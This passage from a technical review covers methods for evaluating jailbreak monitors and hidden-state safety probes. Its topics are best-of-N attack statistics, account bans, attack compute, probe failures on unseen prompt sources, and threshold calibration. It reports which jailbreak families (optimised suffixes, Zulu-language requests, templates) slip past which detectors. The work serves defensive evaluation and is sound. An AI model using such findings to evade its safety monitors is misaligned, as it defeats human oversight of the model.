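Attempts are rarely independent, however. A 2% success rate in a test is usually an average over many requests, some of which are much easier to get through than others. In the extreme case, 2% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only 2% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the cases in between by drawing each request's success probability from a Beta distribution, which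 runs from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α/(α + β), and for large N the share of requests for which all N attempts fail shrinks in proportion to N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, for example, the average is again 2%, but 100 attempts succeed on about 52% of requests instead of 87%. After 1,000 attempts the share is about 80%, whereas independent attempts with a uniform 2% success rate would succeed on practically 100% of requests. Variation between requests always lowers this share for a given average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for several answers sampled from the same prompt, which fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

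Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random alterations of the text did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first try but did better by the fifteenth. An evaluator who compares attacks on single attempts may therefore pick the wrong one for the test.

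Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Feng and colleagues assume a fixed success probability for each request, but a person who learns from failures will improve. If the probability rises from 2% to 5% after 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 97%, compared with 87% if it stays at 2%.

Account bans limit the number of attempts, but how much depends on how often failures raise an alarm. Suppose a service closes an account at the third alarm. If every failed attempt raises an alarm, the attacker has at most three tries per account and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^3, or 5.9%. Making 100 attempts would take 34 accounts. But many failures are plain refusals that the monitor may not flag. If only one failure in ten raises an alarm, the chance of a success before the third alarm is about 43%. Banning at the first alarm would limit attackers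 more, but with a 1% false-positive rate per message and independent errors, it would also ban 63% of innocent users within 100 messages.

Clymer and colleagues propose testing account bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the evaluators tell them when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks, which sets the penalty for each ban. A red-teamer who works for 20 hours and incurs five bans, each with a three-hour penalty, has a total time of 35 hours. The evaluators plot each red-teamer's fulfilled requests against this total time, and the developer can compare the curve with how long a novice would be willing to continue.

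### Plotting success against compute

Working hours are not a natural measure of automated attacks, and counting attempts hides large differences in compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) therefore plots the share of successful attacks against the average number of arithmetic operations per request. The paper reports the compute at which each curve first reaches 50% success. It measures compute in TFLOPs (trillions of operations) and estimates that running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes 2NL operations.

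GCG takes a lot of compute by this measure. In their version, each step evaluates 128 candidate suffixes and computes gradients, which they count as 131 passes. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, each step therefore takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 operations, or about 183 TFLOPs. Generating a 250-token answer takes about 3.5 TFLOPs. An attack that wraps requests in ready-made templates only needs to generate an answer and have a judge model evaluate it at each step.

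Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models against GCG, template attacks and PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. None of the tests included a hidden-state monitor. Their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests show why it is useful to consider the attacker's compute as well.

| Model size | GCG: compute to 50% | GCG: success in 10 steps | Templates: compute to 50% | Templates: success in 10 steps |
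|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed for an attack rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest with GCG, but only 2.8-fold with templates. Part of the increase comes from each pass through a larger model using more compute. An attacker trying to save compute would use the templates, so a claim based on GCG alone would greatly overstate the compute needed to attack the largest model.

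Later training did not always make models harder to attack. All three attacks succeeded on every request against the base version of Tulu3-8B, an open model. The next version, fine-tuned on example answers, was the most resistant of the four, and neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% success against it. After two further training stages, the success rate of templates had risen from 50% to 90%, and the compute they needed had halved. Safety training of Qwen3-4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Against that safety-trained model, the compute templates needed to reach 50% success varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, so a claim should name the kind of harm.

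GCG suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. Their success rate levelled off at 15%, so using more compute to search on the small model would not have helped the attacker much.

These figures do not show what a determined attacker would need. The attacks stopped after ten steps, so GCG tried at most 1,280 candidates per request. Nasr and colleagues describe the standard attack as 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 in total. "Never reached 50%" therefore means only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues also list the lack of adaptive attacks and their reliance on an automated judge as limitations.

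Researchers disagree about whether making an attack more expensive counts as robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it can deter attackers as effectively as making the attack fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* holds that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust, and Nasr and colleagues don't consider a day on a GPU cluster a real barrier. At the scale of these experiments, the second view is stronger. A GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours, or about one to three minutes per request. A 20-fold difference matters only if it puts the attack beyond the compute budget of the attacker named in the claim.

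In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) object to measuring the attacker's budget in compute. Attacks that use equal compute can send very different numbers of prompts to the target, and rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions act on the number of prompts. Outsiders also can't calculate the compute of a closed model whose size is secret. For a hosted model, the robustness claim should therefore set separate limits on prompts sent to the service and on the attacker's private compute. The four-key attack on activation watermarking, for example, searched 1,000 candidates in private and needed to send only 16.

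## Test on prompts from sources the monitor has not seen

Before running any attack, evaluators should check whether the monitor works on prompts from sources it wasn't trained on. Even attackers who don't know the monitor exists will phrase requests differently from the people who wrote its training data. If the monitor misses plain harmful requests from a new source, attackers can evade it without searching for a jailbreak.

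Developers usually build training data by combining public collections, many of which contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones. Any feature that identifies such a collection then also predicts the label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that learns to flag text formatted like WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and to pass text formatted like emails from the Enron corporation. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

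A random split hides the shortcut because it puts prompts from every collection into both the training set and the test set. Suppose all the harmful prompts in a dataset are commands and all the harmless ones are questions. A probe that learns to flag commands will classify every prompt in a random test set correctly, but it will misclassify every prompt in a second dataset where the harmful prompts are questions and the harmless ones are commands.

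### Probes that failed on new sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of points, on the last-layer hidden state of each prompt's last token. For the in-distribution test, they combined one of seven collections of harmful prompts with one of four collections of harmless ones, using at most 500 prompts from each, and held out a random 20% for testing. Accuracy was consistently above 98%.

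They then trained probes on harmless prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested these probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, three sources not used in training. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe flagged, so the Dolly columns show false alarms and the others show detections.

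| Model | BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench | ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
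| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The paper summarises the loss of accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but its detailed results show drops of 56 to 99 points on the two harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and 4 to 21 points on Dolly. No attacker was involved, since HarmBench and AdvBench predate the probes and nobody altered their prompts to avoid detection.

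The threshold may explain part of such a drop, but it can't explain all of it here. If all scores are lower on new sources, harmful prompts may fall below the threshold while still scoring higher than harmless ones, and lowering the threshold would fix the problem. But in 9 of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. The Gemma 3 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts, so every Dolly prompt it flagged scored higher than every HarmBench prompt.

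Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned. First, they trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases, not hidden states. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the in-distribution test, and most exceeded 95%. Words and short phrases were therefore enough to solve the task, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on them.

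The second experiment used the harmless rewrites mentioned earlier, such as the question about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the rewrites to remove the sentence patterns of the harmful originals, and the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes were evidently reacting to the phrasing, but a paraphrase changes several things at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

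Third, they tested safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Changing the probe's layer or type did little to help. In three models, probes on the first, middle or last layer detected only 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the harmless rewrites. Yet when Wang and colleagues prompted three of the models to judge whether prompts were harmful, each model classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections. The probes had not learned to detect harmfulness from the hidden states, even though the models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

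The experiments don't support the paper's conclusion that probing itself causes the failure, because each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one. A probe trained on many sources should be less likely to rely on features specific to one of them.

### Hold out whole sources and whole families

Fomin tested probes on a benchmark of 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In this procedure, called leave-one-dataset-out, the evaluator trains a probe on all collections but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection.

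On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out whole collections gave 0.912. This means the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUROC gap between the two tests ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. These results are much better than the near-total failures in the table above, but the two studies use different measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra sources helped.

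The prompts in a collection's official test set come from the same source as its training prompts, so they don't show how a monitor handles new sources. For the six collections that have official test sets, Fomin's probe was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points more accurate on those sets than on the same collections when it was trained without any of their prompts.

The gap also appears in collections that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, averaging 12.5 points across five of them. Some purely harmless collections are so easy that the probe scores almost perfectly whether or not it has seen them, which makes the overall gap look smaller. Evaluators should therefore report results for each source separately.

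Several details decide whether the test is really a test on unseen sources:

- Collections that share material should be left out together. Fomin merged two, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both use the same system prompts about guarding a password.
- A jailbreak family, such as role-play or encoded text, may occur in several collections. Evaluators should run a second test that leaves out the whole family wherever it occurs. Leaving out families alone isn't enough either. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector based on hidden states, was tested on new attack types but within the same datasets.
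- Developers should choose the layer, the token position and all other settings without looking at the source left out. In Fomin's tests, reading the last token of the user's message instead of the last token of the whole input lowered accuracy on HarmBench from 65% to 43%, but raised it on a collection of email injections from 29% to 71%. Someone who picked the position afterwards could make either result look good.

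Fomin also looked for the shortcuts directly by training a classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from. Using the hidden states, it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest collection. Accuracy was 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, each ideally representing one concept.

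To see which features the harm classifier depended on, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight w_j^(−i) after leaving out collection i. The retention score is the smallest ratio over all collections:

r_j = min_i [w_j^(−i) / w_j].

If a feature's weight is 0.8 with all collections but 0.1 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.125, and most of its apparent value came from recognising Enron emails. A negative score means the feature switched from suggesting harm to suggesting harmlessness, or the reverse. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model.

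According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), the earlier work did not find that these shortcuts caused the gap. The probes may also fail because each new source contains kinds of harm that the training data didn't cover.

### Control for the words

A second kind of test keeps the same source but removes the easy clues. The simplest version trains a word-count classifier on the same data as the probe. If the classifier does nearly as well as the probe, the test can't show that the probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) ran this check on 14 public safety datasets. Word counts alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all 14 and close to 1.00 on the easiest.

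Evaluators can make the test harder by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one in nearly the same words. One of Wu and Wei's pairs matches a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home with one about printing stage money. For jailbreaks, they put both requests in a pair into the same template, so the probe can't use the template to tell them apart. If only the harmful prompts in its training data were in jailbreak templates, a probe might just learn to recognise the templates.

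Even carefully paired prompts can contain words that hint at which request is harmful. Wu and Wei had Claude write more than half a million pairs while a program tracked words that appeared too often on one side. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. For "own", the harmless side led by 14,815. Editing about half of the one-sided pairs for the six most imbalanced word families cut these gaps to 7,377 and 5,988. Paired data therefore still require a word-count classifier.

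Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* how much such controls can change the interpretation of a result. They built PRISM, a linear probe that screens instructions for household robots. Some are openly dangerous, like "ignite the curtain", and others describe a dangerous action in harmless words, like "microwave an egg".

The first test used 300 safe and 300 unsafe tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. A 25-keyword rule divided the tasks already labeled unsafe into 113 openly dangerous ones and 187 whose danger is physical.

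| Measure | PRISM on Qwen2.5-3B | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Openly dangerous tasks detected | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Physically dangerous tasks detected | 81.3% | 70.1% |
| False-positive rate | 13.7% | 19.7% |

The last column shows that a classifier using only word counts can achieve most of the probe's 86.2% accuracy, so that figure is not strong evidence that the probe represents physical danger. The word-count classifier even did slightly better than the probe on the openly dangerous tasks, which is unsurprising because keywords define that group.

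For a second test, the team generated 10,000 instructions to put one of 48 objects in one of 38 places. An instruction was unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place combined to cause harm, as with a metal fork in a microwave. Every object and place appeared in both safe and unsafe instructions, which used the same sentence patterns. The word-count classifier scored an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing, while PRISM scored 0.905.

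That 0.905 was still too high, because the random split put the same combinations of object and place into both training and test data, in different sentences. When the team reassigned the labels to be unrelated to physics, the probe still reached 0.735 by memorising combinations. When they then kept each combination entirely in either the training or the test data, PRISM's AUROC fell to 0.718, and the probe with meaningless labels fell to 0.398.

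The score can fall below 0.5 because of the balancing. If an object has five safe and five unsafe combinations and one unsafe combination goes into the test set, the training data contain five safe and four unsafe. Anything learned about the object then points slightly towards "safe", which is wrong for the test combination. The 0.718 score should therefore be compared with 0.398, and the difference suggests that the hidden states contain some information about physical danger.

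The information is of limited practical use so far. On a 2,000-instruction subset, PRISM missed 31.0% of unsafe instructions and flagged 34.9% of safe ones. The developers had also picked PRISM's layer using the random split. The test controls for words, but all the instructions came from the same generator, so it doesn't show how PRISM would do on instructions from another source.

### What helps on unseen sources

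Developers could try to improve a weak monitor by collecting more labeled prompts or by moving to a larger model. Wu and Wei measured the effect of both using 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and between 32 and one million labels. They define a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC. For probes that read all layers, the error with D labels on a model with N billion parameters roughly follows

E(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N), where F = A × N^(−α).

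F is the limit that the error approaches as labels are added, and it falls as the model gets larger. A, α and B are constants fitted to each task and model family. For jailbreaks on Qwen2.5, they are 0.172, 0.207 and 2,135. For the model with 14.8 billion parameters, the formula predicts an error of 0.120 with 10,000 labels and 0.101 with 100,000, with a limit of 0.098. For the model with 32.8 billion parameters, it predicts an error of 0.085 with 100,000 labels. These figures are approximate, since the formula typically differs from the measured errors by about 0.025 on this task.

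However, the improvement was measured on familiar sources. In the tests for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, Wu and Wei kept both halves of each test pair out of training, but the training data still included other examples from the same collections and jailbreak templates. Their test of whether statements are true is closer to a test on unseen sources, because it left whole types of fact out of training. The error on that test fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. But all the statements came from one database, and recognising falsehood is a different task from recognising harm.

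The results in *False Sense of Security* provide no evidence that probes on larger models are better at detecting prompts from unseen harmful collections. The larger Gemma and Llama models had lower detection rates than the smaller ones in all eight comparisons, and the Qwen2.5 results showed no steady trend. Those probes had little training data and read only one token, so better probes might still benefit from larger models. More labels from the same sources are unlikely to help a probe generalize to other sources. Adding sources might help, but none of these results isolates that effect.

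Fomin tried several standard remedies for differences between sources, but none closed the gap. The remedies included adversarial training, removing the directions that identify a dataset, giving some training examples more weight, and balancing the classes.

Prompting the model has worked better. The models in Wang and colleagues' study could classify prompts when asked, so a probe might do better if it reads the hidden state just after a request to classify. David and Fomin tested this by adding a short text after the user's message. The main version, 29 tokens long, tells the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the last added token, and the system then discards the added text so that it doesn't affect the answer the user receives.

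They tested on 13 collections, each time leaving the tested collection out of training. Nine contained malicious prompts, which they ranked against a shared pool of harmless ones because AUROC can't be computed on a collection with only one label. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding nothing.

| Text added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
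| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real ones, so most of the gain seems to come from asking the model to classify. Naming the real classes gave extra benefit mainly at strict thresholds. The added text may work by aligning the "malicious" directions of different sources in the hidden states. In Gemma, these directions initially differed between sources but lined up better with the added text. In a separate test, the added text raised AUROC on held-out sources from 0.74 to 0.93.

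The main version improved the result in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection, and gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 on a 100-point scale. Classification prompts also beat a neutral instruction in 38 of 52 comparisons, though David and Fomin do not claim this advantage for Qwen. Averages can hide large losses. For example, the instruction to read carefully lowered Llama's result on Mosscap from 83 to 63.

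Nine collections are also few for a statistical test, even if each one contains more prompts. Of the approaches here, prompting has the best evidence of helping on unseen sources, but David and Fomin don't claim that it removes the gap.

A monitor that passes these tests generalizes to the sources and families in them, but it may still fail on others, just as some of the Gemini probes failed on long prompts. The evaluator also still has to measure false alarms on real traffic. A robust monitor has to pass these tests because attackers can use any wording, including that of a source the monitor handles badly. Passing doesn't establish robustness, though, because the people who wrote the held-out prompts were not trying to get past this monitor.

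## Set the alarm threshold on realistic traffic

Evaluators have to report a false-positive rate with any detection rate, because a monitor that flags 90% of all prompts at random detects 90% of attacks. They have to measure the false-positive rate on prompts like those the service receives and fix the threshold before running any attack.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of these raises 90 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate.

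| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |

The last column is the monitor's precision. If π is the base rate (the share of all prompts that are harmful), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

At a 1% false-positive rate, detecting every harmful prompt would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Overlooking how rare harmful prompts are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for computer intrusion detection systems.

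The base rate depends on the kind of harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, cites earlier work that puts malicious queries at about 8% of real-world use. At that base rate, 89% of alarms would be correct with a 1% false-positive rate. The base rate is much lower for a monitor that targets one rare harm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who use probes to detect requests about biological weapons, assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of traffic. Since the true rate is usually unknown, evaluators can report the detection and false-positive rates and calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

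The precision a service needs depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, the monitor with the 1% false-positive rate creates 336 hours of work per million prompts, and the other creates about 20. If an alarm only sends the prompt to a second classifier, a 1% rate may be fine. If that classifier dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct ones, about 500 false and 86 correct alarms remain, which is close to the second row of the table. Evaluators should therefore say whether a false-positive rate describes the monitor alone or the whole system.

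### How to fix the threshold

The usual procedure starts from a false-positive budget, say 1%. The evaluator collects harmless prompts, splits them into two parts, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of the first part, the calibration set, exceeds. The evaluator then measures the threshold's actual false-positive rate on the second part and keeps the threshold fixed for every attack.

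Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that calibrating a threshold on test data easily produces over-optimistic results. An evaluator who has seen the attacks' scores can set the threshold just below them and report excellent detection, but the next attacks may score slightly lower and go undetected. Lowering the threshold after an adaptive attack is worse, because the attacker stopped searching once a prompt scored below the old threshold and might have pushed the score further down against a lower one.

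Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many prompts. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% false-positive target, only two prompts lie above the threshold, so chance largely determines where it falls. If a monitor raises no alarms on 200 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless prompts with no alarms, and more if any occur.

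### Thresholds from curated prompts

Researchers often calibrate on prompts from a curated dataset, because these are clean and easy to obtain. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens when such a threshold meets real users. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four detectors that read a model's internals:

- a linear probe, trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts that did not include the jailbreaks in the test;
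- MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states at each layer with those of the same 1,600 prompts;
- HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a direction associated with refusal;
- GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of reference prompts.

They also included a text filter that flags passages with high perplexity, meaning a language model assigns them low probability. For each detector, they set a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly. They then applied the same threshold to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. The table gives the percentage flagged.

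| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

A small calibration set alone could raise a 5% rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 results are above that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

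The excess false alarms had made detection look better than it was. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts, the probe's average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. MTK's fell from 97% to 57% on Llama-2. On prompts from nanoGCG, a version of GCG, changing only the harmless prompts that set the threshold reduced MTK's detections from 39 of 42 to 18. The higher figure agrees with the 95% detection of GCG prompts that MTK's developers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, using a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts.

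Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts, which put the threshold too low. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that some of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. That can't explain the perplexity filter's low threshold, because the filter has no reference prompts. The size of the calibration set wasn't the cause either, since MTK thresholds from equally small ToxicChat samples gave fewer false alarms. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Some of the remaining "false" alarms may be correct, because WildChat's harmless labels come from an automatic process.

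Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly. Similarly, when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set two of their text-based systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Public conversation logs are therefore a reasonable substitute when an evaluator can't access a service's own traffic, but the developer still has to check the rate in operation.

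Harmless prompts chosen to be difficult help identify who will face false alarms, such as a shopkeeper asking about shoplifting methods, but they are the wrong basis for a threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expect false-positive rates on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, to be well above those on normal traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that HSF, a classifier on the hidden states of a model's last layer, flagged 5% of ordinary Dolly prompts but 32% of OR-Bench prompts. Adding OR-Bench prompts to HSF's harmless training data lowered its false-positive rate on OR-Bench only to 27% and cut its detection of GCG prompts from 38% to 23%. MTK flagged just 2% of OR-Bench prompts, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were also difficult ones of this type.

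### How a high AUROC can hide a missed attack

AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss a whole family of jailbreaks once the threshold is set. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold so that 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts raise an alarm, and every prompt in one jailbreak family scores just below the 50th-highest harmless prompt. Each attack outranks 950 of the harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the monitor catches none of the attacks. In general, a monitor that detects no attacks at a false-positive rate f can still have an AUROC of up to 1 − f, which is 0.99 at a 1% rate.

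Something similar happened to MTK. The table gives its AUROC for six of the twelve families, along with its detection rate for each after the threshold was recalibrated to a 5% false-positive rate on ToxicChat.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 3% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3% | 0.975 / 75% | 0.958 / 69% | 0.866 / 11% |
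| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 94% | 0.984 / 96% | 0.925 / 11% | 0.961 / 74% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58% | 0.960 / 86% | 0.928 / 12% | 0.957 / 79% |
| nanoGCG | 0.914 / 43% | 0.991 / 95% | 0.978 / 88% | 0.985 / 92% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 77% | 0.956 / 83% | 0.977 / 91% | 0.939 / 73% |

Zulu prompts are harmful requests written in Zulu, and DrAttack splits a request into parts. SAA ("simple adaptive attacks") prompts combine a template with an optimised suffix, and they adapt to the model rather than to a monitor. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, but all of them when it flagged 7.6%. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing these scores could have reported either detection rate.

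The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones, each with a different request. MTK did no better on these, catching 11% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 94% and 97% of them. The researchers had not optimised the suffixes for the new requests, so some of the prompts may no longer work as jailbreaks.

Other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. In some other cases, the detector ranked prompts poorly. The linear probe's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was only 0.586, so no reasonable threshold would have helped. An evaluator needs both the AUROC and the detection rate to tell whether a missed family requires a different threshold or a different detector.

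### Stricter false-positive rates

A 5% false-positive rate means 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, which few services could accept. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore repeated the test at 1%, again with thresholds set on ToxicChat. The figures below are averages over the twelve families.

| Model | Probe: AUROC | at 1% | at 5% | MTK: AUROC | at 1% | at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
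| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 36% | 71% | 0.935 | 13% | 57% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 42% | 68% | 0.962 | 17% | 74% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 29% | 51% | 0.943 | 16% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 19% | 40% | 0.912 | 37% | 55% |

No internal detector did better than the probe's 42% on Llama-3. The detectors' ranking also depends on the threshold. On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK is ahead by AUROC and at a target false-positive rate of 5%, but the probe catches about twice as many attacks at 1%. On Vicuna, MTK's lead at the 1% target is hard to interpret because its threshold actually flagged 2% of the held-out harmless prompts.

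Text classifiers can show the same reversal. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting a model reason before it classifies improves overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate it reduced one safety classifier's detection rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

At 1%, the probe caught no SAA prompts on any of the four models. The perplexity filter caught all of them on three models and 25% on Vicuna, although its average detection rate across all attack families was only 9% to 17%. A text filter that needs little compute can therefore catch attacks that a hidden-state monitor misses, at least until attackers make their suffixes read like ordinary text.

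Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks and assumed an attacker with no access to the detector, so these gaps appeared without any attempt to evade detection. An attacker who tries a few published methods will soon find the family that the detector catches least often, which makes the lowest detection rate across families more informative than the average. On Llama-2, for example, MTK caught 57% of attacks on average but 3% of those in Zulu. A missed prompt is not necessarily a successful attack. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had called harmful, only 3 contained help that someone could act on. The results also come from fairly old, small models and a probe that was never trained on jailbreaks, so they can't be used to estimate how production monitors perform.

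### Measures that focus on low false-positive rates

The case against relying on AUROC comes partly from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One attack was right 59.5% of the time but failed completely at low false-positive rates, where another attack with only 53.5% accuracy did better. They point out that AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, where no detector is useful. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate and plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes.

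A detection rate at one point can be noisy, though, as the jump from 11% to 100% for SAA shows. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use log-space AUROC, the area under the curve when the false-positive rate runs from 0.001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If d(f) is the detection rate at false-positive rate f, and a perfect detector is to score 1, then

log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ d(10^u) du, with u running from −3 to −1.

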